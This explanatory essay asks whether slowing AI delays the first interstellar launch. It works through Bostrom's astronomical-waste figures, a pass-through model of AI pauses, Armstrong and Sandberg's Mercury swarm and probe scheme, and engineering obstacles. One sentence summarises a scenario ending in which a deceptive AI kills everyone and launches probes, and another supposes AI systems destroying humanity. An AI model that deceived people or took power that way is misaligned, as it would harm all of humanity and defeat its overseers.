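# Does Slowing AI Delay the Start of Cosmic Expansion?

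## The question and the two dates it connects

Cosmic expansion is the spread of Earth-originating civilisation, or of its machines, to other stars and galaxies. It is not possible today, but many people expect artificial intelligence to make it possible by doing the research and running the industry that starships need. Some infer from this that if governments or companies delay AI by a year, the first ships will leave a year later. This inference connects the date advanced AI arrives with the date expansion starts. Advanced AI arrives when AI can do nearly all the research and industrial work that people do, and can direct machines that do the physical part. Expansion starts with the first launch of a craft able to settle another star system and build further craft there.

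Whether a delay in AI would also delay the start of cosmic expansion is mostly a question of fact, although people tend to encounter it in moral arguments about what would be lost by waiting. Some accept that the delay would carry over. Others expect star travel to run into obstacles of its own, or expect humanity to wait before leaving, whatever its machines can do. Still others think the start date hardly matters, since the stars will burn for billions of years. Pass-through, the share of an AI delay that reappears as delay in the start date, helps compare these positions. A ten-year AI delay would postpone departure by ten years if pass-through is 1, and would not postpone it at all if pass-through is 0.

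### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry about delay its standard form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He begins with suns that light and heat empty space, irreversibly using up energy that could support minds or other things of value. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic had already estimated that each century of delay loses 10^46 potential lives in our own supercluster of galaxies, but he had assumed that all the lost energy was usable, which no known technology comes close to allowing. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he considered only machines that engineers had at least outlined.

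The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, and Bostrom assumes that simulating a person's surroundings adds little to that. Each star could therefore support 10^25 simulated people, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or around 3 × 10^28 per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

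For people who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he offers a second count of biological humans only. If each star supports 10^10 people, a little more than the Earth does now, the supercluster holds 10^23, and each second of delay means more than 10^13 fewer lives.

Bostrom needs some ethical assumptions to get from lost lives to lost value. The lives must be worth living, and a person's welfare must not count for less because many others are also well off or because that person lives later. Bostrom thinks weaker versions of these assumptions would be enough, so moderately discounting the future or preferring variety to sheer numbers need not change the result. On such a view, bringing settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity could. Yet Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that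 cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The figure per second holds even though settling the supercluster would take many millions of years. If the first launch slips by one second and nothing else changes, settlers reach every star one second later and get one second less use from it before it burns out. Adding up that lost second over 10^13 stars gives the total loss. This works because the launch date does not affect when stars burn out. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), calls this kind of end exogenous, in contrast to an endogenous end, which comes sooner when progress comes sooner. If a civilisation were bound to collapse a fixed time after setting out, a late start would delay the collapse by the same amount, so the civilisation would lose no time at the end.

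Bostrom considers advancing technology, or the economic productivity behind it, by just enough to bring settlement forward by a second. He gives no argument that faster technology generally brings earlier settlement, and this is the step that matters most for the question of AI. For technology as a whole, the step needs little argument. Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, culture and moral norms all a year ahead, in which case a launch would presumably come a year sooner too. He distinguishes this from a gain in only some fields, which the fields left behind might then hold back. An AI pause slows one field while the rest of civilisation carries on, so whether it delays the launch by the same amount depends on which field's progress was limiting the launch date.

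People still cite Bostrom's paper when they argue about AI. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster development and objects to the use of Bostrom's reasoning against it. He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could settle it themselves. The definition of cosmic expansion counts Earth's machines as well as its people, so expansion could start even if no humans survived. Barnett also doubts that slowing AI would have permanent and predictable effects on the far future. A later start date would be a permanent effect, though a small one in proportion, and it would support his case for faster development. He does not use this argument, and rests his case on medicine and prosperity for people now living.

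Bostrom has moved in a similar direction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when the arrival of superintelligence would be best for existing people and leaves the impersonal question for later work, so his 2003 paper remains his treatment of cosmic delay. The *Astronomical waste* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that many writers now use that paper's title phrase to mean a complete failure to expand. The distinction matters because, by the entry's estimate, a year's delay loses about one part in ten billion of what complete failure would lose.

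### Which event counts as the start

Bostrom wrote about settling a supercluster, which has no single date, so this report dates the start of cosmic expansion to the first launch of a craft able to start settlement. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is heading out among the stars, but its launch doesn't count because it will never build anything. A self-replicating probe would count, even with no people aboard, because it uses local material at its destination to build copies of itself and other structures.

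Expansion could also be dated from first arrival instead of first launch, because nobody can use another star's energy before getting there. The trip to the nearest star would take more than four years even at the speed of light, and could take centuries at speeds that engineers find easier to imagine. If the travel time is fixed, a later launch delays arrival by the same amount. But a crew that leaves later in a faster ship may arrive first. Arrival therefore depends on both the launch date and the ship's speed, and an AI pause might affect these differently. Dating expansion from the launch separates the two effects.

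Another candidate is the completion of a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting a star to capture much of its light. A swarm around the Sun would end most of the waste of the Sun's energy, and it might supply the energy for launches. But the Sun is only one of Bostrom's ten trillion stars, so nearly all of the loss he counts would continue until ships reached the others. It is also unclear whether the swarm or the first launch would come first. The swarm would have to be built first if launching a craft takes that much power, but if it takes much less, the first probe could leave long before any swarm was finished.

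### What an AI pause stops

The word "pause" covers proposals that would have very different effects on when advanced AI arrives. The best-known proposal is narrow. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, the institute repeated this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) and added that systems already on the market could stay in use.

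A six-month halt to large training runs might hardly delay advanced AI at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a blog post surveying a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, gives several reasons. It reports that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the halt, and research on algorithms would slow only slightly. Once the halt ended, companies would make up the lost ground in one jump. Other proposals in the debate included a halt just before AI systems became dangerous, a halt until governments had set up a regulator, and a total stop.

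Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one of the broader restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as a likely cause of extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would start below the scale of models already in use in 2025.

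Scher and colleagues do not think a ceiling on the size of training runs would be enough. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If that continued, after five years a run at the ceiling would be as good as a run 243 times larger had been at the start. The ceiling would therefore delay advanced AI by fewer years than it was in force. For this reason they would also restrict research on algorithms, perhaps for decades, but would leave alone existing models and specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

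A pause can also be defined by its target. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. AI could do nearly all human work without being superintelligent, so a ban that applied only above that level would not delay advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, which would delay advanced AI as well as superintelligence.

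When these proposals work, they all delay the arrival of advanced AI. An AI pause here means any deliberate halt or slowing of frontier AI development that has this effect. Its size is the number of years it adds before advanced AI arrives, which may be much smaller than the number of years set in a treaty.

### A model of the two dates

Four quantities are enough for a basic model:

- *A* is the year in which advanced AI arrives.
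- *d* is the number of years from that arrival until a launch is technically possible.
- *H* is the year in which people would reach the same point by a route without advanced AI.
- *B* is the year in which some further requirement falls into place on a clock of its own. Permission to launch is an example, if governments negotiate it independently of progress in AI.

A craft becomes available by whichever route is quicker, so its date is the earlier of *A* + *d* and *H*. The launch then has to wait for *B* if *B* is later still. In symbols:

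start date = max( min( *A* + *d*, *H* ), *B* )

In this simplified model, a pause moves only *A*. The simplification fits a halt to frontier training better than a halt to AI work in general, which might also slow the engineers and economies that *H* and *B* depend on.

Suppose that advanced AI arrives in 2035, that a launch becomes possible thirty years later, and that people without advanced AI could not launch until 2600. Suppose also that a pause delays advanced AI by ten years. These dates are illustrative, not forecasts. A craft is ready in 2065 without the pause and in 2075 with it. The effect on the start date depends on *B*.

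| *B* | Start date without the pause | Start date with the pause | Delay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2065 | 2075 | 10 years | 1 |
| 2070 | 2070 | 2075 | 5 years | 0.5 |
| 2100 | 2100 | 2100 | none | 0 |

If *B* is 2050, permission comes before the ship is ready, so every year of the pause delays the launch by a year. If *B* is 2100, the ship is ready decades before permission comes, with or without the pause, so the pause only shortens the wait. In the middle row, the ship would be ready five years before permission without a pause, so the pause delays the launch only by the years it lasts beyond five.

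Because of that slack, pass-through depends on the length of the pause as well as on the state of the world. In the middle row, a pause of five years or less has a pass-through of 0, and each further year delays the start by a full year. A thirty-year pause would move the start date from 2070 to 2095, a delay of 25 years and a pass-through of about 0.83. Someone who thinks a short pause causes no delay may therefore agree with someone who thinks a long one causes a large delay. A person unsure about *B* who gave the three rows equal odds should expect a ten-year pause to delay the start by five years on average.

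The route without advanced AI doesn't affect the table because its date, 2600, is so far off. It would matter if *H* were 2070 and *B* were 2050. The craft would then be ready in 2065 without the pause and in 2070 with it, because people would build it without advanced AI before the delayed AI could, and pass-through would fall to 0.5. If *H* were 2060 instead, advanced AI would not affect the start date.

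### Which obstacles can absorb a delay

In the model, a few years' delay in AI can still matter even if star travel is very hard. Suppose *d* is three hundred years instead of thirty because the engineering is very difficult even for advanced AI. A craft is then ready in 2335 without the pause and in 2345 with it. Ten years is a smaller fraction of the wait, but the start date still slips by ten years, so pass-through is still 1. The same is true of any obstacle that people can tackle only after advanced AI arrives, because the time needed to overcome it is part of *d*, however long that takes.

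Suppose people begin three hundred years of work in 2026, and none of it needs advanced AI. The work ends in 2326 whatever happens to AI, so it belongs to *B*, and a ten-year pause in AI development fits within those three hundred years without adding to them. Only obstacles that run in parallel with AI development can absorb delay, because only their remaining time keeps shrinking during a pause.

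When work on an obstacle can begin matters more than how difficult the obstacle is. Endurance tests on a probe might take fifty years. If only advanced AI can design the probe, the tests cannot start before that AI arrives, and all fifty years count toward *d*. Negotiations over who may launch would count toward *B* if governments held them during a pause, but toward *d* if governments waited until ships were nearly ready, even if both led to the same treaty.

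Supporting industries raise the same difficulty. In a comment on his essay, Barnett argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. Starships would presumably need their own suppliers. Ordinary commercial demand could keep some of these growing during a pause, but others might not be worth building until advanced AI made labour cheap enough, so a pause would delay them too.

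Many obstacles will be mixtures, since people can usually make some headway on a problem before better tools arrive. Using the invented dates again, suppose that *B* is early enough not to affect the start date and that all the work needed for a launch is a single body of work. People would finish it in 2600. Advanced AI, taking over in 2035, would finish the remainder in thirty years, about nineteen times as fast. During a ten-year pause, people would do ten years' worth of the work, which would save the AI about half a year. The start date would therefore move back by nine and a half years, a pass-through of about 0.95. In general, if advanced AI does this work *k* times as fast as people do, pass-through is 1 − 1/*k*. If AI were only twice as fast, a ten-year pause would delay the start by five years.

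## The view that a year of AI delay is a year of cosmic delay

If advanced AI did the work needed for a launch ten times as fast as people do, a ten-year pause would delay the start of cosmic expansion by nine years. If AI were a hundred times as fast, the delay would be about nine years and eleven months, effectively the whole length of the pause. Some writers expect a speed-up of about ten times. According to *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI might fit a century of progress into a decade, so anyone who found it plausible that humanity would develop space this century should now find it plausible within two decades.

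The case for this view starts from the fact that nobody can build a self-replicating probe today, and hardly anyone is trying to. Engineers would have to design its parts, the factories that make them, and the launcher. This is research and industrial work, so advanced AI could by definition do nearly all of it, and could work on many pieces at once. At today's pace, people would get through very little of it during an AI pause.

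The view also depends on AI working much faster than people, so its supporters have reason to argue that the first launch would come soon after advanced AI.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme

The most detailed reason to expect a short interval comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which aimed to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens although intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere. If a civilisation can send probes to other galaxies using few resources, then aliens from millions of galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now, and their absence becomes harder to explain. To show that few resources would be needed, Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how humanity could do it. They used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that obey known physics and that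 future engineers could plausibly build, even though nobody can build them yet.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal, the energy comes from the Sun, which gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A Dyson swarm captures it, mostly with large, light mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. The material comes from Mercury, which is rich in iron and already orbits close to the Sun. Half of the planet would be enough to surround the Sun at that distance with mirrors equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this ample, since they expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

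Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity would require 1.8 × 10^30 joules, as much as the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. Nobody could supply that much energy at the start, so the scheme relies on feedback. A small solar array on Mercury powers mining machines and mass drivers, electric launchers that throw material into space. Factories in orbit turn the material into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury. With more power, the mines send up more material, and the factories build more collectors.

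Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels and make four further assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing, or escapes as waste.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

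By a rough calculation, the feedback is strong. A square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would deliver about three gigawatts. Each kilogram needs about nine megajoules to escape Mercury, so a tenth of that power would launch some 33 kilograms a second. In five years, that would be enough material for several hundred square kilometres of new collectors.

Power stays flat for the first five years because no new collectors are ready. It then jumps each time a new generation of collectors starts work, until the jumps merge into smooth exponential growth. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. Without power from new collectors, the original array would need about 300 trillion years to take the planet apart.

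Once the swarm is ready, it powers the launch of self-replicating probes. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands and does the building. Armstrong and Sandberg set an upper limit of 500 tonnes on the replicator's weight, based on a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would need 500 years to copy itself. Their main design uses a 30-gram replicator. They started from the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram yet builds a large solar-powered factory for making more acorns, and allowed extra weight for an AI, manipulator arms and a harsher environment than Earth's.

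The launcher stays behind, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for speeding up. Armstrong and Sandberg considered coilguns, which use magnetic coils to accelerate an object along a barrel, and lasers or particle beams, which wouldn't need a long barrel. In theory, coilguns could turn nearly all of their electricity into motion, but they assumed only half. Most probe designs carry fuel for slowing down at the far end, and this fuel makes up nearly all of their launch mass.

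The probes go directly to every galaxy they can reach, rather than from star to star. Reaching a more distant galaxy takes longer but requires no more energy, because the probe coasts between launch and braking. Each replicator would then build its own swarm and send probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. To allow for collisions on the way, Armstrong and Sandberg would send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99 per cent of light speed.

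They compared four ways of slowing down. The fourth relies on the expansion of the universe, rather than a rocket, to slow probes bound for distant galaxies. The last two columns of the table show how long the whole swarm would have to power the launcher.

| Braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
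|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probe masses in the table are for the 30-gram replicator. The six hours in the paper's title is the fusion figure, the longest of the four. Two-thirds of the sunlight never becomes usable power and the launcher wastes half of the rest, so the probes carry away about one hour's worth of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a civilisation spread over a few star systems could easily power the project with its spare energy, and they did not expect anyone to devote a whole star to it.

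### What they calculated and what they assumed

Much of the scheme is ordinary physics. The Sun's output and Mercury's mass have been measured, the rocket equation gives the fuel needed for braking, and the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies a probe can reach. The five-year processing time and the other inputs to the Mercury calculation are guesses that Armstrong and Sandberg considered conservative. Errors in these guesses matter less than one might expect, because exponential growth soon makes up for a slow start.

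The replicator's weight has a much larger effect on the energy required. With the 500-tonne replicator, the same fusion launch takes 11,400 years instead of six hours. No one has built a self-replicating machine of either weight for use in space, so the six-hour figure depends on a hypothetical machine supported only by an analogy with acorns.

Armstrong and Sandberg also make two general assumptions about technology. The first is that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Living things think and copy themselves, so AI and self-replicating machines should both be possible. The second is that any task that can be performed can be automated, so the size of a task is not a fundamental barrier, even on the scale of a planet.

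They support the second assumption by citing a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating lunar factory. They also argue that a major government could, at great cost, set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, with a factory in orbit to turn the material into collectors. Their scheme is a fully automated version of that operation. Automating it would be extremely hard, because the machines would have to dig, refine metal, make electronics and repair one another with little or no help from Earth. The calculation leaves out this difficulty and limits the mining only by energy, so the scheme always has as many mining machines and factories as its power supply can run.

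*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about who might come to control space, criticizes Armstrong and Sandberg's paper for leaving out what it takes to refine materials and build infrastructure. This is partly fair. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the energy used in refining by setting aside nine-tenths of the power for reprocessing and losses, but they do not model the growth of the refineries.

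In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, a talk given five years after the paper, Armstrong (2018) said the main assumption is that the machines can make everything they need to make more of themselves. He argued that if they can, they will take Mercury apart quickly even if the process is inefficient, and that otherwise nobody will take it apart in any reasonable time.

To complete the swarm, almost all of the material would have to come from beyond Earth. The mirrors would weigh about 1.65 × 10^20 tonnes, so even a millionth of that mass would be 165 trillion tonnes of imports from Earth.

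Starting the expansion requires much less, because one launch is enough. A single fusion probe with a 30-gram replicator would need about 1.8 × 10^21 joules from the collectors, including the launcher's losses. A trillionth of the finished swarm, about 42,000 square kilometres or roughly the area of Switzerland, could supply that in less than six months. If a millionth of those mirrors' mass had to come from Earth, that would be 165 tonnes. A 500-tonne replicator with the same kind of braking would need nearly 17 million times as much energy, but a millionth of the swarm could still launch one in about seven and a half years.

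On these figures, the first craft could leave long before Mercury was fully dismantled, so the first launch could come much less than 31 years after the machines were working. The figures do not include the time to build the launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg gave few technical details of the launcher, but thought it would be highly surprising if none of the many existing proposals worked for such small probes.

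### How soon after AI could a ship leave?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that space settlement would take millennia. A commenter replied that travel might take that long, but saw no reason why launching ships should. At technological maturity, when people or machines have developed nearly all the useful technologies that physics allows, a civilisation would already know how to build its fastest ship. Christiano had been thinking mainly of travel times, and he agreed that ships fast enough to matter could start leaving around the time of the singularity, the period of explosive progress that he expects AI to bring, rather than decades later. This is his judgement of what would be possible, and he gave no calculation to support it. He also expects countries to coordinate before anyone settles space.

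*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that construction of a Dyson swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI able to transform the economy arrives, and would take between 20 and 60 years. The swarm would then be finished between 2055 and 2120. If the start of construction does depend mainly on AI, delaying AI should delay the swarm by about as much, though a first probe might leave before the swarm was complete.

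Some recent scenarios have people going into space only a few years after superintelligence. One is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and humanity starts colonising space roughly two to four years later, at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Colonising space could mean settling Mars, though, so these may not be dates for a first starship. In one of the scenario's two endings, a deceptive AI helps the United States build large numbers of robots, kills everyone, continues to industrialise and then launches self-replicating probes.

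These dates illustrate the view more than they support it. In a story, each event depends on the one before, so if the writers made superintelligence arrive later, they would presumably move space settlement back too. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI ability also moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project and publication, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

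The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since written *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments jointly postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction. A companion blog post, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), contrasts "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033" with a slower path on which people cure cancer in 2035. On the slower path, superintelligences help governments plan humanity's future among the stars only after 2040. If the nanobots mark the start of large-scale work in space, a ten-year delay to superintelligence seems to delay that start by seven years or more.

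However, that plan delays superintelligence far more than it delays advanced AI. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and then run millions to billions of copies. These systems can do most white-collar jobs and work on nearly every research problem, while the economy grows at double-digit and sometimes triple-digit rates. This comes close to meeting the definition of advanced AI, and it happens years before 2040.

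A superintelligence that arrived in 2040 would therefore start with a much larger economy than one that arrived in 2030, and might need less time to build a starship. If building starships takes only large numbers of capable workers and factories, the work could even begin in the 2030s. The first launch would be delayed by the full ten years only if nothing done before superintelligence helped towards it.

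### A proof that it is possible, not a schedule

Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicating machines to become available "over the next few millennia". In his talk, Armstrong allowed a few thousand years for the technology and said that this rounds to zero on a cosmic scale. We can't infer from such a long estimate that a starship would follow soon after AI. The 31-year calculation starts once the machines work, so it doesn't include the time advanced AI would take to develop them. The paper also remarks that civilisations could finish launching their probes within a few decades of gaining dangerous technologies, but it counts self-replication among those technologies, so this estimate leaves out the development time too.

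The paper also does not show that advanced AI is the only way to get such machines. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that replicators might come from reprogrammed living cells or even modified animal brains, and Freitas's 500-tonne design needed only basic AI. This work could continue during a halt to large AI training runs, though perhaps slowly.

People could also start building the swarm during a pause. Armstrong guessed that the world could build the first square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury in about 15 years if everyone wanted to. Advanced AI that arrived afterwards could skip that step. Starting early would shorten the delay only if governments or companies chose to pay for it, and Armstrong thought it unlikely that anyone would do it exactly this way.

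Comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* raise several doubts about how long the swarm would take. One reader asked why it should take more than 20 years and less than 60. The author had rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model and tried it with asteroids instead of Mercury, with collectors closer to the Sun, and with refining taken into account. The new model was unpublished, partly because it was unfinished and partly because the author worried that showing how easy a swarm might be to build could be dangerous. The author accepted that readers should treat the range as a subjective opinion.

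The reader thought the estimate was too slow. A colony weighing a billion kilograms would have to grow about 10^14-fold to use up Mercury. If it doubled every month, this would take about four years, provided it could get rid of its waste heat. The author agreed that allowing five years to turn material into collectors was very conservative for a world with advanced AI, and suggested that days or weeks might be enough. Armstrong had also said in his talk that a real project would take 15 years or less, probably using large asteroids.

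The author also described the paper's five years as essentially the doubling time, which makes the original scheme sound slower than it is. According to the author, 99 per cent of the material leaves Mercury in the last four years, which requires the amount mined to double about every seven months. Reducing the processing time would still speed up the scheme.

The author thought the real limit might be a scarce material, such as one needed for onboard computers or the argon that ion engines use as propellant. Armstrong and Sandberg had considered a similar problem for uranium. Even if uranium made up only about one part in a hundred million of Mercury, that would be around 20 tonnes for each probe in their largest launch. They accepted that other elements might have to come from elsewhere in the solar system. That would complicate the loop, although a first launch could use a small stockpile.

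Another commenter objected that most of the technology doesn't exist. Small groups with little money study separate capabilities a space factory would need, such as using local materials and beaming power. The commenter compared the gap between their work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme. The machines would have to cope with radiation and send power and data over vast distances.

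If this commenter is right, the short intervals in the scenarios are too optimistic. But that would do little to reduce pass-through and may raise it, because small, poorly funded teams would close very little of the gap during an AI pause.

A short interval between advanced AI and the first possible launch can count against the view that each year of AI delay delays expansion by a year. Suppose that *AI 2027* is right about the pace and that a starship could be ready in 2031, but that governments will not agree on who may launch until 2036, whatever happens to AI. A pause of up to five years would then not delay the launch. If AI took thirty years to build the ship, every year of the pause would delay the launch by a year.

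## The view that star travel has obstacles of its own

Breakthrough Starshot, the most ambitious plan so far for a flight to another star, stalled even though its scientists found no technical flaw in the basic idea. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, lasers cost thousands of times more than the plan allowed, engineers had assembled the sail material only in pieces millimetres across, and most of the pledged money never arrived.

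That history suggests that engineering, rather than intelligence, will set the date of the first launch. Even with a good design, lasers can still be expensive, and engineers can't be sure that a machine will still work after a century in space. If problems like these hold up the launch, advanced AI might come ten years earlier or later with little effect on the launch date.

But advanced AI would also do the engineering and factory work, so it should solve a shortage of engineers or cheap lasers. An obstacle would offset much of the delay from an AI pause only if people could start working on it during the pause and AI could not speed up that work much.

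### Stopping at the other end

Starshot's probes would have flown past their target at a fifth of the speed of light, but a craft that will build something there has to stop. Most designs carry fuel for braking.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses the relativistic rocket equation to find the smallest mass a probe can have at launch:

launch mass = payload × e^( (*c*/*u*) × artanh(*v*/*c*) )

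Here *v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *u* is the speed of the engine's exhaust and *c* is the speed of light. At low speeds artanh(*v*/*c*) is close to *v*/*c*, so the exponent is roughly *v*/*u*. Doubling the probe's speed therefore roughly squares the ratio of launch mass to payload.

Sandberg puts the exhaust speed at 4 per cent of light speed for a fission rocket, which gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, and at 11.9 per cent for a fusion rocket, which gets it by joining light ones. A perfect photon rocket would turn its fuel entirely into light, so its exhaust would travel at light speed. His formula gives these launch masses for every kilogram that arrives:

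| Speed to lose (share of light speed) | Fission | Fusion | Perfect photon rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 1.05 kg |
| 10% | 12 kg | 2.3 kg | 1.1 kg |
| 20% | 160 kg | 5.5 kg | 1.2 kg |
| 50% | 920,000 kg | 100 kg | 1.7 kg |

Fission works well up to about a tenth of light speed, but at half light speed it takes an absurd amount of fuel, so Armstrong and Sandberg needed a 35-tonne fission probe to deliver a 30-gram replicator at that speed. Fusion works much better, but everything except the fuel counts as payload, including the engine, and nobody has flown a fusion engine of any size. If the craft also had to use its own engine to speed up, the figures in the table would have to be squared.

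Antimatter comes closest to the perfect rocket, because matter and antimatter turn into energy when they meet. An antimatter engine would have to keep its fuel away from its walls and direct the energy out of a nozzle. The writer Ed Regis treats these difficulties as reasons to doubt that anyone will reach the stars. In a review written for the Global Priorities Project around 2014, on whether people could colonise other stars, Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replies that Regis picked the most speculative engines and passed over fission and fusion.

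A probe might also avoid carrying fuel for braking. Sandberg mentions the magsail, a magnetic field that would slow the craft by pushing against the thin gas between the stars. Leaving out the fuel would remove most of the launch mass, though engineers would have to show that a magsail works.

### Surviving the trip

At a tenth of light speed, a one-milligram grain of dust would hit a spacecraft with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. Beckstead calculated this to check Regis's claim that hitting a grain of salt at high speed would be like meeting a hydrogen bomb. At 1 per cent of light speed, the same grain would carry the energy of one kilogram of TNT. The most detailed paper he found recommended designing craft that fly at a tenth of light speed or more to withstand grains of a hundredth of a milligram, which at a tenth of light speed would also carry the energy of about one kilogram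 of TNT. He thought shielding could probably withstand such impacts, since some bunkers and armoured vehicles already survive explosions of this size.

A 30-gram probe can't carry heavy shielding. Sandberg estimates the worst case by comparing the energy of a dust grain's impact with the energy that holds the probe's atoms together, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. He takes 2.5 micrograms as a plausible mass for a grain that would be a common hazard. By his formula, such a grain could destroy a bare 30-gram probe travelling faster than about 13 per cent of light speed. A five-kilogram probe would be safe up to about 91 per cent, which is slower than the 99 per cent at which Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes would travel. The estimate is rough, because a real grain would blast a cone through part of the probe and leave the rest, and a shield could take some of the damage.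 Carrying fuel for braking would also help by making the probe heavier.

To a fast-moving craft, the gas between the stars acts like a beam of protons fired at its front. Sandberg calculates that at 87 per cent of light speed, the gas would deliver 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. At a fifth of light speed, his formula gives only about 110 watts per square metre. Heat alone would not melt a one-metre cube of iron until well above 99 per cent of light speed. Slow damage to the material is harder to predict, because the protons go deep into the craft and set off showers of other particles.

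Engineers can study much of this on Earth by firing particle beams at samples, and fast probes within the solar system would provide more data. The research doesn't require advanced AI or a flight to another star.

A spacecraft's parts also have to last the whole trip. At a tenth of light speed, a probe would take 42 years to reach the nearest star, and a trip to another galaxy would take millions of years. The physicist Geoffrey Landis told Beckstead that settling other stars may depend on machines that keep running for centuries or even tens of millennia, which hardly any machine can do today. He thought repair systems might solve the problem, but wasn't sure anyone could build them. Sandberg considered durability a solvable engineering problem. Voyager 1 had run for more than 36 years without a critical failure when Beckstead wrote, so a flight of several decades would have some precedent.

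Endurance trials need not last as long as the flight, even though they look like something that thinking can't speed up. Engineers often age parts faster by heating them, irradiating them or running them without a break. A craft that could make its own spare parts would not need parts that last for millennia, but it would have to carry the material and energy for repairs, because there is almost nothing to mine along the way. Making a craft durable is therefore partly a matter of building machines that can make other machines.

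### Machines that copy themselves from raw rock

Existing machines are much further from being able to copy themselves than existing engines are from the speeds in the table. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), an essay on the long-running interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, calls a self-copying probe "far beyond our capabilities". It points out that the most advanced Mars rovers cannot grow, as even the simplest bacterium can.

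One reader replied that machines could mine, refine and build most of their own parts if someone supplied the high-tech components. That might work on the Moon or Mercury. At another star, nobody could send more computer chips, so the craft would have to bring them, and the supply would run out as the machines copied themselves. To keep copying themselves, they would have to make every part, including the chips.

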